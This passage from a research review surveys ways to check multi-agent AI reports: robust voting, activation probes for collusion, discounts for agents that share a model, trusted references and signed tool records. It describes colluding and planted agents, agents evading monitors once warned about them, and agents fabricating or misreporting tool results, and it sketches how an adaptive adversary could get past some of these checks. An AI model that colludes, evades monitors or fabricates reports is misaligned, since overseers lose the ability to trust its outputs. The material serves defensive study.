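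The planted adversary didn't test either weakness, because it sent a stored answer to an unrelated question. A receiver that works through the problem can easily reject such an answer. On the commonsense questions, the answer might even have been in the wrong format, such as an option number in reply to a true-or-false question. Wolf and colleagues' opposers would have been a harder test because they argued about the question at hand.

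In Jo and Park's scheme, some agents write answers and others, the evaluators, mark them. Every evaluator marks every answer out of 20 on five criteria, including factual fabrication. The scheme combines the evaluators' marks for each answer using the geometric median, and the answer with the highest combined score wins. There is no leader, unlike in several earlier schemes, where a leader proposes one answer for the rest to vote on. In those schemes, a faulty leader can waste a whole round, and a mediocre proposal can win even though another agent has a better answer.

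On 100 questions from a general-knowledge test, the scheme chose the right answer 71 times. Jo and Park estimated scores of 64 and 50 for two kinds of leader-based voting without running either system. They assumed that the leader's answer would rank about a third or halfway down the list of answers, and counted how often an answer at that rank was right.

Jo and Park tested resistance to faulty evaluators on a single question. One of the ten answers was planted, and eight honest evaluators, using models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, gave it between 0 and 39 marks out of 100. They then added colluding evaluators that gave the planted answer 100 and every other answer 0. The scheme still chose a correct answer with up to six colluders, but it chose the planted answer with seven.

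Jo and Park say that seven colluders exceed the method's limit, but a majority of the evaluators, eight of 15, were still honest. The geometric median guarantees only that a minority can't move the result arbitrarily far, and on a scale that ends at 100, the colluders don't need to move it far. The colluders also gave identical marks, while the honest evaluators' marks were scattered, so the seven could pull the result harder in one direction than the eight could in the other.

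The ordinary median of the total marks would have withstood all seven. Two correct answers would have scored 66, the lowest total any honest evaluator gave them, and the planted answer 39, the highest total any honest evaluator gave it.

The honest agents' marks were not very reliable either. One correct answer received totals ranging from 19 to 100. A wrong answer from an honest agent had a combined score of 83.0, higher than two of the correct answers. The planted answer was easy to recognize because it contained advertisements and altered numbers. Jo and Park acknowledge that it showed "clear signs of malicious content" and that a planted answer with high marks might have won more easily.

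### Looking for collusion inside the models

Comparing reports can miss agents that coordinate in secret, so some researchers examine the models' activations instead. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, ran a probe on each agent and combined the results into a score for the group. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding group scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

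Rose and colleagues trained the probes on committee discussions, then tested them on blackjack games in which agents secretly signaled information about the cards to each other. The best way of combining the probes scored 0.99 to 1.00 on each of four open-weight models. Reading the transcripts worked much less well. Even with examples of collusion from the committee discussions, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of 20 colluding runs. No single way of combining the probes was best on every task, and the probes worked less well on collusion that had arisen without instruction.

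Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, argue that such results are misleading. In earlier tests, every colluder had been told to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman therefore added agents that were given the same instruction but refused it. They generated 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews. Colluders tried to push through a bad decision in 1,000 of the discussions and 504 of the reviews. The probe from Rose and colleagues' benchmark could not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). A second published detector, which Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

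Training a probe with refusers as examples of honest agents seemed to fix this, raising its AUROC to 1.00. But the AUROC fell to 0.61 when Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction and the private messages from what the model read, because the probe had mostly learned to recognize the text of the prompt.

Mohsin and Rahman describe two other pitfalls. The first is scoring a discussion after the group has voted, because the result of the vote reveals the collusion. A rule that only looks for votes for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote and detected nothing before it. The second concerns comparisons with monitors that read the public discussion. In 57% of the collusion attempts in committee discussions, no colluder argued for the bad decision in public before the vote, so any such monitor had little to find. The best monitor of public positions they could build caught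 5% of the committee attempts at a 1% false alarm rate.

The agents' activations do seem to contain some information about their decisions. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical prompts, let each one choose whether to collude, and trained a probe on the choices. The probe still had an AUROC of 0.73 with the instruction removed. At a false alarm rate of 1%, its best version caught 45% of collusion attempts in the committee discussions and 49% in the code reviews. If one committee in 100 colluded, an operator watching 10,000 committees would catch 45 of the 100 colluding ones and also investigate 99 honest ones.

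A further test used agents with the goal trained into the model's weights, so no prompt mentioned collusion, and the probes still identified those agents. But all of these detectors need every agent's activations, which companies that offer models only as an online service don't normally provide.

### What the planted agents did not do

The two games about numbers tested agreement, not accuracy. The honest agents started with random numbers, so there was no true value to find.

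The experiments that used questions with right answers mostly took them from exams, and agents answered them without tools. None let an agent fabricate a result on its own, as Kaynar and colleagues did by breaking the tools of single agents. Most of the planted agents either had instructions to mislead or received false material to pass on. If an agent filled a gap with its own prediction, its report would probably be more believable than an advertisement or an answer to a different question. Mohsin and Rahman's refusers also show that instructions leave traces a detector can learn, and an agent that fabricates without instructions doesn't leave those traces.

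Few of the planted agents adapted to the check. Anand and Pappas's adversaries didn't know about the trimming, and Wolf and colleagues tested their clustering only against attacks they had already designed. The agent that claimed full confidence was well suited to the confidence vote and defeated it. The researchers then tested the same agent, with no new tactic, against receiver scoring, where its confidence claims had no effect.

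When researchers did tell agents about a check, it became less effective. Mohsin and Rahman kept one of their alarms at a fixed threshold and warned all the agents that a monitor was reading their activations. The alarm then caught 71% of collusion attempts, down from 87%, and only 55% when they also told the colluders to evade it. False alarms fell too, and resetting the threshold recovered much of the lost detections. The colluders had no training or practice in evasion.

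A similar test of receiver scoring would be easy to run. The adversary could write several worked solutions to the actual question, each with one wrong step, have a copy of the receiver's model score them, and send the highest-scoring one.

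## Experiments that discount related agents or check reports against outside evidence

A consumer that has asked the same agents many questions can use their answers to estimate which agents are reliable, even if it never learns which answers were right. Researchers call this truth discovery. It works badly when agents agree because they share a model. Experiments have tested two ways to fix this, giving related agents less weight and comparing reports with evidence that the agents don't control.

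### Estimating reliability from agreement

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard model in 1979. In its simplest form, each agent gives the right answer with a fixed probability r, and otherwise picks one of the wrong options at random. The consumer knows neither the right answers nor the agents' reliabilities, so it estimates each from the other:

1. It treats all agents as equally reliable, so its first estimate of each answer is the most common one.
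2. It estimates each agent's reliability as the share of questions on which the agent gave the estimated answer.
3. It estimates the answers again, giving more weight to the agents that now look more reliable, and repeats steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

In step 3, an agent multiplies the odds of its answer, against any one alternative, by

r(K − 1) / (1 − r)

where K is the number of options. With four options, an agent with r = 0.8 multiplies the odds by 12, and one with r = 0.5 multiplies them by 3.

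This works well if the agents err independently. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) simulated 13 independent agents with accuracies from 30% to 92%. The Dawid-Skene model found the right answer 99.2% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a majority vote.

But step 2 measures agreement rather than accuracy. Suppose three copies of one model always give the same answer and are right on 50% of four-option questions, while two independent agents are each right on 80%. The copies win every vote, so the consumer estimates their reliability at 100%. It estimates each independent agent's reliability at only 43%, the share of questions on which that agent matches the copies. The consumer therefore ranks the worse agents first, and further rounds give them even more weight.

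In 2009, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava proposed addressing a similar problem among websites by looking for sites that shared false values. Two accurate sites will often have the same true value, but they are unlikely to arrive at the same false one separately. For example, two independent agents that are each right 80% of the time will both give the right answer to 64% of four-option questions, and the same wrong answer to only 1.3%. If one copied the other, those figures would be 80% and 20%. A shared right answer multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.25, while a shared wrong answer multiplies them by 15. But the consumer has to know which answers are wrong to use this method.

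### One vote for each group

Berti-Equille's main experiment had 13 agents answer multiple-choice questions. Six agents ran on Llama 3.2, four on Qwen 2.5, and one each on Mistral, Phi-3.5 and Gemma 2. Agents with the same base model differed in their prompts, their access to retrieved documents, the number of answers they sampled or, in one case, the size of the model. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the Llama agents were the least accurate (43% to 49%) and the Qwen agents the most accurate (76% to 83%).

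Berti-Equille's method gives each agent in a group of k related agents a weight of 1/k. Each agent's factor in the odds formula is raised to the power of its weight, so three related agents that would each have multiplied the odds by 12 now multiply them by 12 in total. The six Llama agents count as about one vote, and all 13 agents as about five. In the example of three copies and two independent agents, this weighting raises the vote's accuracy from 50% to 84% if the consumer breaks ties at random.

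If the consumer knows each agent's base model, it can form the groups by base model. It can also group agents that often give the same answer, whether or not that answer is right. On 160 MMLU questions, the second method recovered the base-model groups exactly.

| Method | 160 questions | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 62.4% | 67.4% |
| Dawid-Skene | 50.0% | – |
| Discount by provenance | 71.6% | 70.7% |
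| Discount by agreement | 71.6% | 70.2% |

On the 10,000 questions, Berti-Equille's own version of the Dawid-Skene model scored 63.3% without the discount, again below the majority vote.

Dawid-Skene did badly because it followed the largest group. On 98.8% of the 160 questions, it chose the most common answer among the six Llama agents, which was right only 47% of the time. It also tended to rate the less accurate agents as more reliable. Its reliability estimates had a rank correlation of −0.62 with the agents' real accuracy. With the discount by agreement, the correlation was +0.94. On the 10,000 questions it was +0.68, and on two other benchmarks the estimates were too unstable to rank the agents.

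Nearly all the gain in accuracy came from the weights. A single weighted vote with no reliability estimates scored 71.7% on the 160 questions. The fractional votes also mattered. Accuracy was only 67.2% when each group cast one whole vote for its majority answer, which hides any disagreement within the group.

Berti-Equille also planted a group of agents that all gave the same wrong answer to each question in ARC, a school science test. The majority vote collapsed once the planted agents outnumbered the others. The discounted methods had very different results:

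| Basis for the discount | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Provenance, with the planted agents' shared model known | About 86% |
| Agreement, with their provenance hidden | About 72% |
| Shared errors | About 46% |

The last row applies the idea of copy detection, using the current estimates to decide which answers are wrong. When the wrong group is the majority, its answers become the estimated truth, so its members appear to make no errors and keep their full weight. Honest agents can lose weight because their shared right answers look like shared mistakes. Counting raw agreement avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on any estimate of the truth.

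Weights based on provenance are only as reliable as the provenance records. If six planted agents each claimed a different base model, they would get six votes, while the 13 real agents would get five. Even accurate labels can fail to show that models are related, as with the two companies' models in Kim and colleagues' study.

Weights based on agreement are harder to manipulate, but the planted agents made detection easy by agreeing on every question. Members of an adaptive group could give different answers to most questions and the same false answer to the one that mattered. They might then agree too rarely overall for the consumer to group them together.

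### When the largest group is right

A discount takes votes away from any group that agrees, including one that agrees because its members are right. To measure this drawback, Berti-Equille repeated the comparison with 713 smaller selections of the 13 agents on each of four benchmarks. On MMLU, discounting by provenance beat the majority vote in 98% of the randomly chosen selections where the largest group was not the most accurate, with a median gain of 10 percentage points. It lost to the majority vote in 84% of the randomly chosen selections where the largest group was the most accurate, with a median loss of 3 points.

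Similarly, adding ten slightly altered copies of the best agent to the full group raised the majority vote from 61.2% to 80.8%, while the discounted vote stayed at 71% to 72%.

With the original 13 agents, discounting produced a statistically clear gain only on MMLU. On TruthfulQA, which offers popular misconceptions as wrong answers, discounting by provenance scored 58.6%, compared with 65.0% for the majority vote, but that difference could be due to chance.

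Berti-Equille tested whether two statistics that can be computed without knowing the right answers predict when discounting will help: how often the largest group agreed with the rest, and how often the discount changed the winning answer. Over all the selections, their AUROCs were 0.53 and 0.51, hardly better than chance. Other statistics might do better, but a large group that is right and one that is wrong can produce the same pattern of agreement, which is the basic difficulty in Kosut and Tong's argument about corrupt sensors.

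Choosing the agent that did best on 20 questions with known answers beat every aggregator on three of the four benchmarks. On MMLU, this method scored 80.5%, compared with 71.1% for the discounted vote. The fourth benchmark was so easy that almost every method scored about 97%.

This group suited that approach because its best agent was far better than most of the others. In *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (Kallem, 2026), three models of similar size answered questions from four benchmarks, and a program trained and tuned on about 3,200 labeled questions chose among their answers. The program used the similarity of the answers, scores for the quality of the reasoning and each model's past accuracy. It beat the best single model by 4.6 percentage points and the majority vote by 8.1. Combining agents can therefore still do better than relying on the best one when the consumer has many labels.

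### Comparing reasons instead of counting votes

The consumer can also look at why the agents disagree. Yang and colleagues built a system that splits each agent's reasoning into steps and merges the matching steps into a tree that forks wherever the agents diverge. At each fork, a judge model compares the next few steps on each branch and picks the better-supported branch. They trained the judge not to favor a branch just because more agents had taken it.

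This improved on majority voting by about 3.2 percentage points on average across four ways of organizing the agents and four benchmarks. When the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, the system chose the right answer in 65% of cases on school arithmetic and 82% on a set of competition problems.

This method suits mathematics because a judge can find a mistake in a calculation by reading it. But if an agent invents a revenue figure of $53.0 million and says it came from the accounts, the judge has to open the accounts to discover the fabrication.

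### What judges gain from a reference

*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) measured how much outside evidence helps a panel of three small open-weight models judge whether short claims are true. The models judged the claims first from memory and then with a trusted reference. Zhou and Lin made the false claims by changing a number or a name in true ones, such as moving a film's release date by two days. The table covers the false claims that GPT-4o, a stronger model, had recognized as false.

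| False claims | Accepted by all three from memory | Expected if they erred independently | Accepted by all three with a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 214 with a changed number | 15.9% | 5.1% | 0% |
| 286 with a changed name | 3.1% | 0.2% | 0% |

Like Kohli's nine judges, these three were wrong together much more often than independent judges would have been. When given references, they never unanimously accepted a false claim, although 214 claims are too few to rule out a rate of up to about 1.4%. The test was also easy, because each reference directly contradicted the altered detail.

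A harder test used 190 true and 190 false scientific claims from the SciFact dataset. The judges first voted from memory, then voted again with a reference, but only on the claims that a majority had accepted. Zhou and Lin compared carefully chosen references with sentences retrieved by BM25, a simple keyword search.

| Reference | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1% | 59.5% |
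| Passage chosen by the dataset's annotators | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| Full abstract of the paper | 1.6% | 50.5% |
| One sentence from keyword search | 1.6% | 29.5% |
| Three sentences from keyword search | 2.1% | 32.6% |

The search found a relevant sentence for only 30% of the false claims when it returned one sentence, and for 44% when it returned three. The judges still accepted few false claims, apparently because they tended to reject claims that the retrieved sentences didn't support. This tendency also led them to reject about half of the true claims they had accepted from memory. With a poor search, a consumer would reject many true reports but accept few false ones.

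A reference can also make judging worse. In another test, Zhou and Lin added a self-contradiction to true claims, such as faulty arithmetic or dates in an impossible order. The panel accepted 1.3% of the altered claims when judging from memory but 13.8% when given a reference. The prompt asked whether the claim was consistent with the reference, and the reference didn't mention the added part.

The results also depend on which claims the consumer checks. Looking up an answer only when the agents disagree misses every unanimous mistake. In the test with changed numbers, the majority vote from memory accepted 42.7% of false claims. Looking up only the disagreements reduced this to 20.1%. Looking up every claim the majority had accepted reduced it to zero, and took about 151 references per 300 claims instead of 140. But it accepted only 58% of true claims, compared with 76% when only disagreements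 were looked up, because it never reconsidered claims the majority had rejected.

Larger models didn't solve the problem. Three models with 27 to 72 billion parameters unanimously accepted 21 of the 190 false scientific claims from memory, compared with 10 for the panel of smaller models. When the larger models were given full abstracts, a majority of them accepted only 2.

### Signed records of tool calls

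Zhou and Lin's judges had references that nobody had tampered with. In an agent pipeline, the evidence often passes through the agent that wrote the report, so how reliable a check is depends on which parts of that evidence the agent can't change.

One way to check an agent's reports is to compare them with a signed record of every tool call, written by the software that runs the tools rather than by the language model. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) tested a system that records each tool's name, input, output and number of results. The model can't forge a record because it doesn't have the signing key. Comparing its report with the records can therefore reveal a reference to a call that never happened, or a claim of five emails when the tool found three. This check would be useful for the agents in Gurram's study that wrote down a result before the tool had run.

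Basu tested the system on 1,800 prepared answers, 1,200 of which contained planted errors in equal numbers of six kinds:

| Planted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| Tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| Claim that a search found nothing | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact from a tool's output | 89.1% |
| Wrong number of results | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as a tool's output | 82.3% |
| Source that the agent never opened | 78.4% |

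These rates average 87%, although Basu gives an overall figure of 91%. The system raised false alarms on 4% of the sound answers.

The agent still chooses what to ask the tool and how to describe the result. It can look up the wrong year's accounts and receive a genuine record of that lookup, which reveals the mistake only if the consumer compares the recorded input with the question. It can also paraphrase the output misleadingly or label its own guess as a direct observation. Output from a faulty tool gets a valid record too. When Kaynar and colleagues' tools returned half of a file without warning, a signature would have confirmed only that the agent reported what it received.

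*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) checks an agent's claims that it has done something, such as saving a file. A separate program passes messages between the agent and its tools and signs the records, so code running inside the agent's process can't reach the signing key. In 60 live runs, the system caught 25 of 26 false claims but also flagged 13 of 34 sound ones. Matching a model's own wording to the records may be harder than checking prepared answers. The agent can also act outside the system if it has another route, such as direct command-line access.

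Maxwell's software also merges web pages with similar wording, so that several copies of one story don't count as independent sources. It merged every set of copies when about 15% of the text differed, 40% of the sets when about 30% differed, and none when about 45% differed. An agent can easily rewrite a page that much, so copy detection for text in general can miss copied falsehoods.

### Numbers, reruns and citations

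A consumer can look for each reported number in the agent's output files instead of checking the tool calls. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, studied research papers written by AI agents, along with the files from their experiments. They labeled 256 numbers by hand. Of the 53 results without proper support, 47 appeared in the files but belonged to something else, such as a different experiment or a single run presented as an average. One paper gave 1.57 as the overhead of a quantum-computing method, but in the files 1.57 was the number of seconds a step took.

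A check that only looked for the value somewhere in the files therefore accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter check that compares the words around a number in the paper with the label beside it in the file. It also tests nearby values, such as 0.4573 for a reported 0.4583, and accepts the reported number only if it matches better than all of them.

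Of the 85 numbers that this check accepted, 78 had proper support. But it accepted only about a quarter of all the numbers, and most of the rest were also sound, so treating every unconfirmed number as fabricated would be wrong more often than right. A language model given the same evidence accepted 95% of the sound numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the strict check.

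The agent still controls the files, so it can write an invented result into a correctly labelled file and pass the strict check. A signed record of the run that produced the file would make this harder, but the record has to belong to the right claim. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Actions with Receipts* that a citation and an execution record can both be genuine but unrelated to the claim they accompany. They propose a record that ties each claim to an exact passage, the version of the source and the steps that produced the claim.

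Running the code again is a stronger test, because the consumer produces its own output. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried this with 188 collections of agent-written code and reports. They had to exclude 92, mostly because data or trained models were unavailable. Of the other 96, only 33 reproduced the reported results. Many of the failures had practical causes, such as missing files, so failure to reproduce a result doesn't show that it was invented.

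In 8 of the 33 successful cases, the code didn't do what the report described or had another serious flaw. The agent controls the code as well as the report, so a rerun can reproduce a number without confirming where it came from. For example, the agent in *PRBench* that drew its figures from a ready-made formula would produce the same figures every time. Shen and colleagues therefore rerun the code and also inspect it. Their automated system made the right decision on both parts for 71% of the collections.

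An agent can also prevent a rerun by leaving out information needed for it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, found that 83% of these systems release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds and execution traces that an independent rerun may need.

Citations are easier to test, at least superficially. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 3% to 13% of the URLs that models cited were made up and 5% to 18% didn't open, some because the page had since disappeared. Giving agents a tool to test their links reduced the share that didn't open to less than 1%.

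An agent can still pass a link check by citing any page that exists, and most of the bad citations in Manrique and colleagues' study were to real laws. Link checking might even lead an agent to replace a dead link with a working but irrelevant one.

### The price of another agent and the price of a check

Once several agents agree, another one may add very little. In the earlier example with a 1% chance of a common fault, seven unanimous "yes" answers gave odds of 22 to 1, and an eighth "yes" would reduce them to 18 to 1. A check that doesn't share the fault can do much more. When Zhou and Lin gave their judges full abstracts, 96 of the 113 true claims the majority had accepted passed the second vote, compared with only 3 of the 40 false ones. Passing therefore multiplied the odds that a claim was true by about 11. An equally good check would raise the 22 to 1 odds in the earlier example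 to almost 250 to 1.

In Zhou and Lin's experiments, a judge's answer cost about $0.000004, so obtaining the reference accounted for nearly all the cost of a check. In the test with changed numbers, the consumer prevented 0.42 false acceptances per reference, so a reference was worth buying if it cost less than 42% of the harm from accepting a false claim. For changed names, the limit was 16%.

These limits depend heavily on the share of claims that are false, which was half in the experiment. If only 5% had been false, the same acceptance rates would give a limit of about 4% for changed numbers, because the consumer would use most of its references to confirm true claims.

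In Basu's tests, asking a model the same question twice detected 45% of the planted errors and added $0.03 and three to five seconds per answer. Comparing the answer with signed tool records detected about twice as many errors, took 12 milliseconds and cost nothing extra. Rerunning an experiment can cost as much as the original work, so an operator could compare every report with these records but rerun only some experiments.

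For the seven revenue reports, checking the accounts would take about as much work as getting one more agent's report. The consumer should get the accounts directly from the company or the regulator, because an agent that supplies both the revenue figure and the accounts can make them match.
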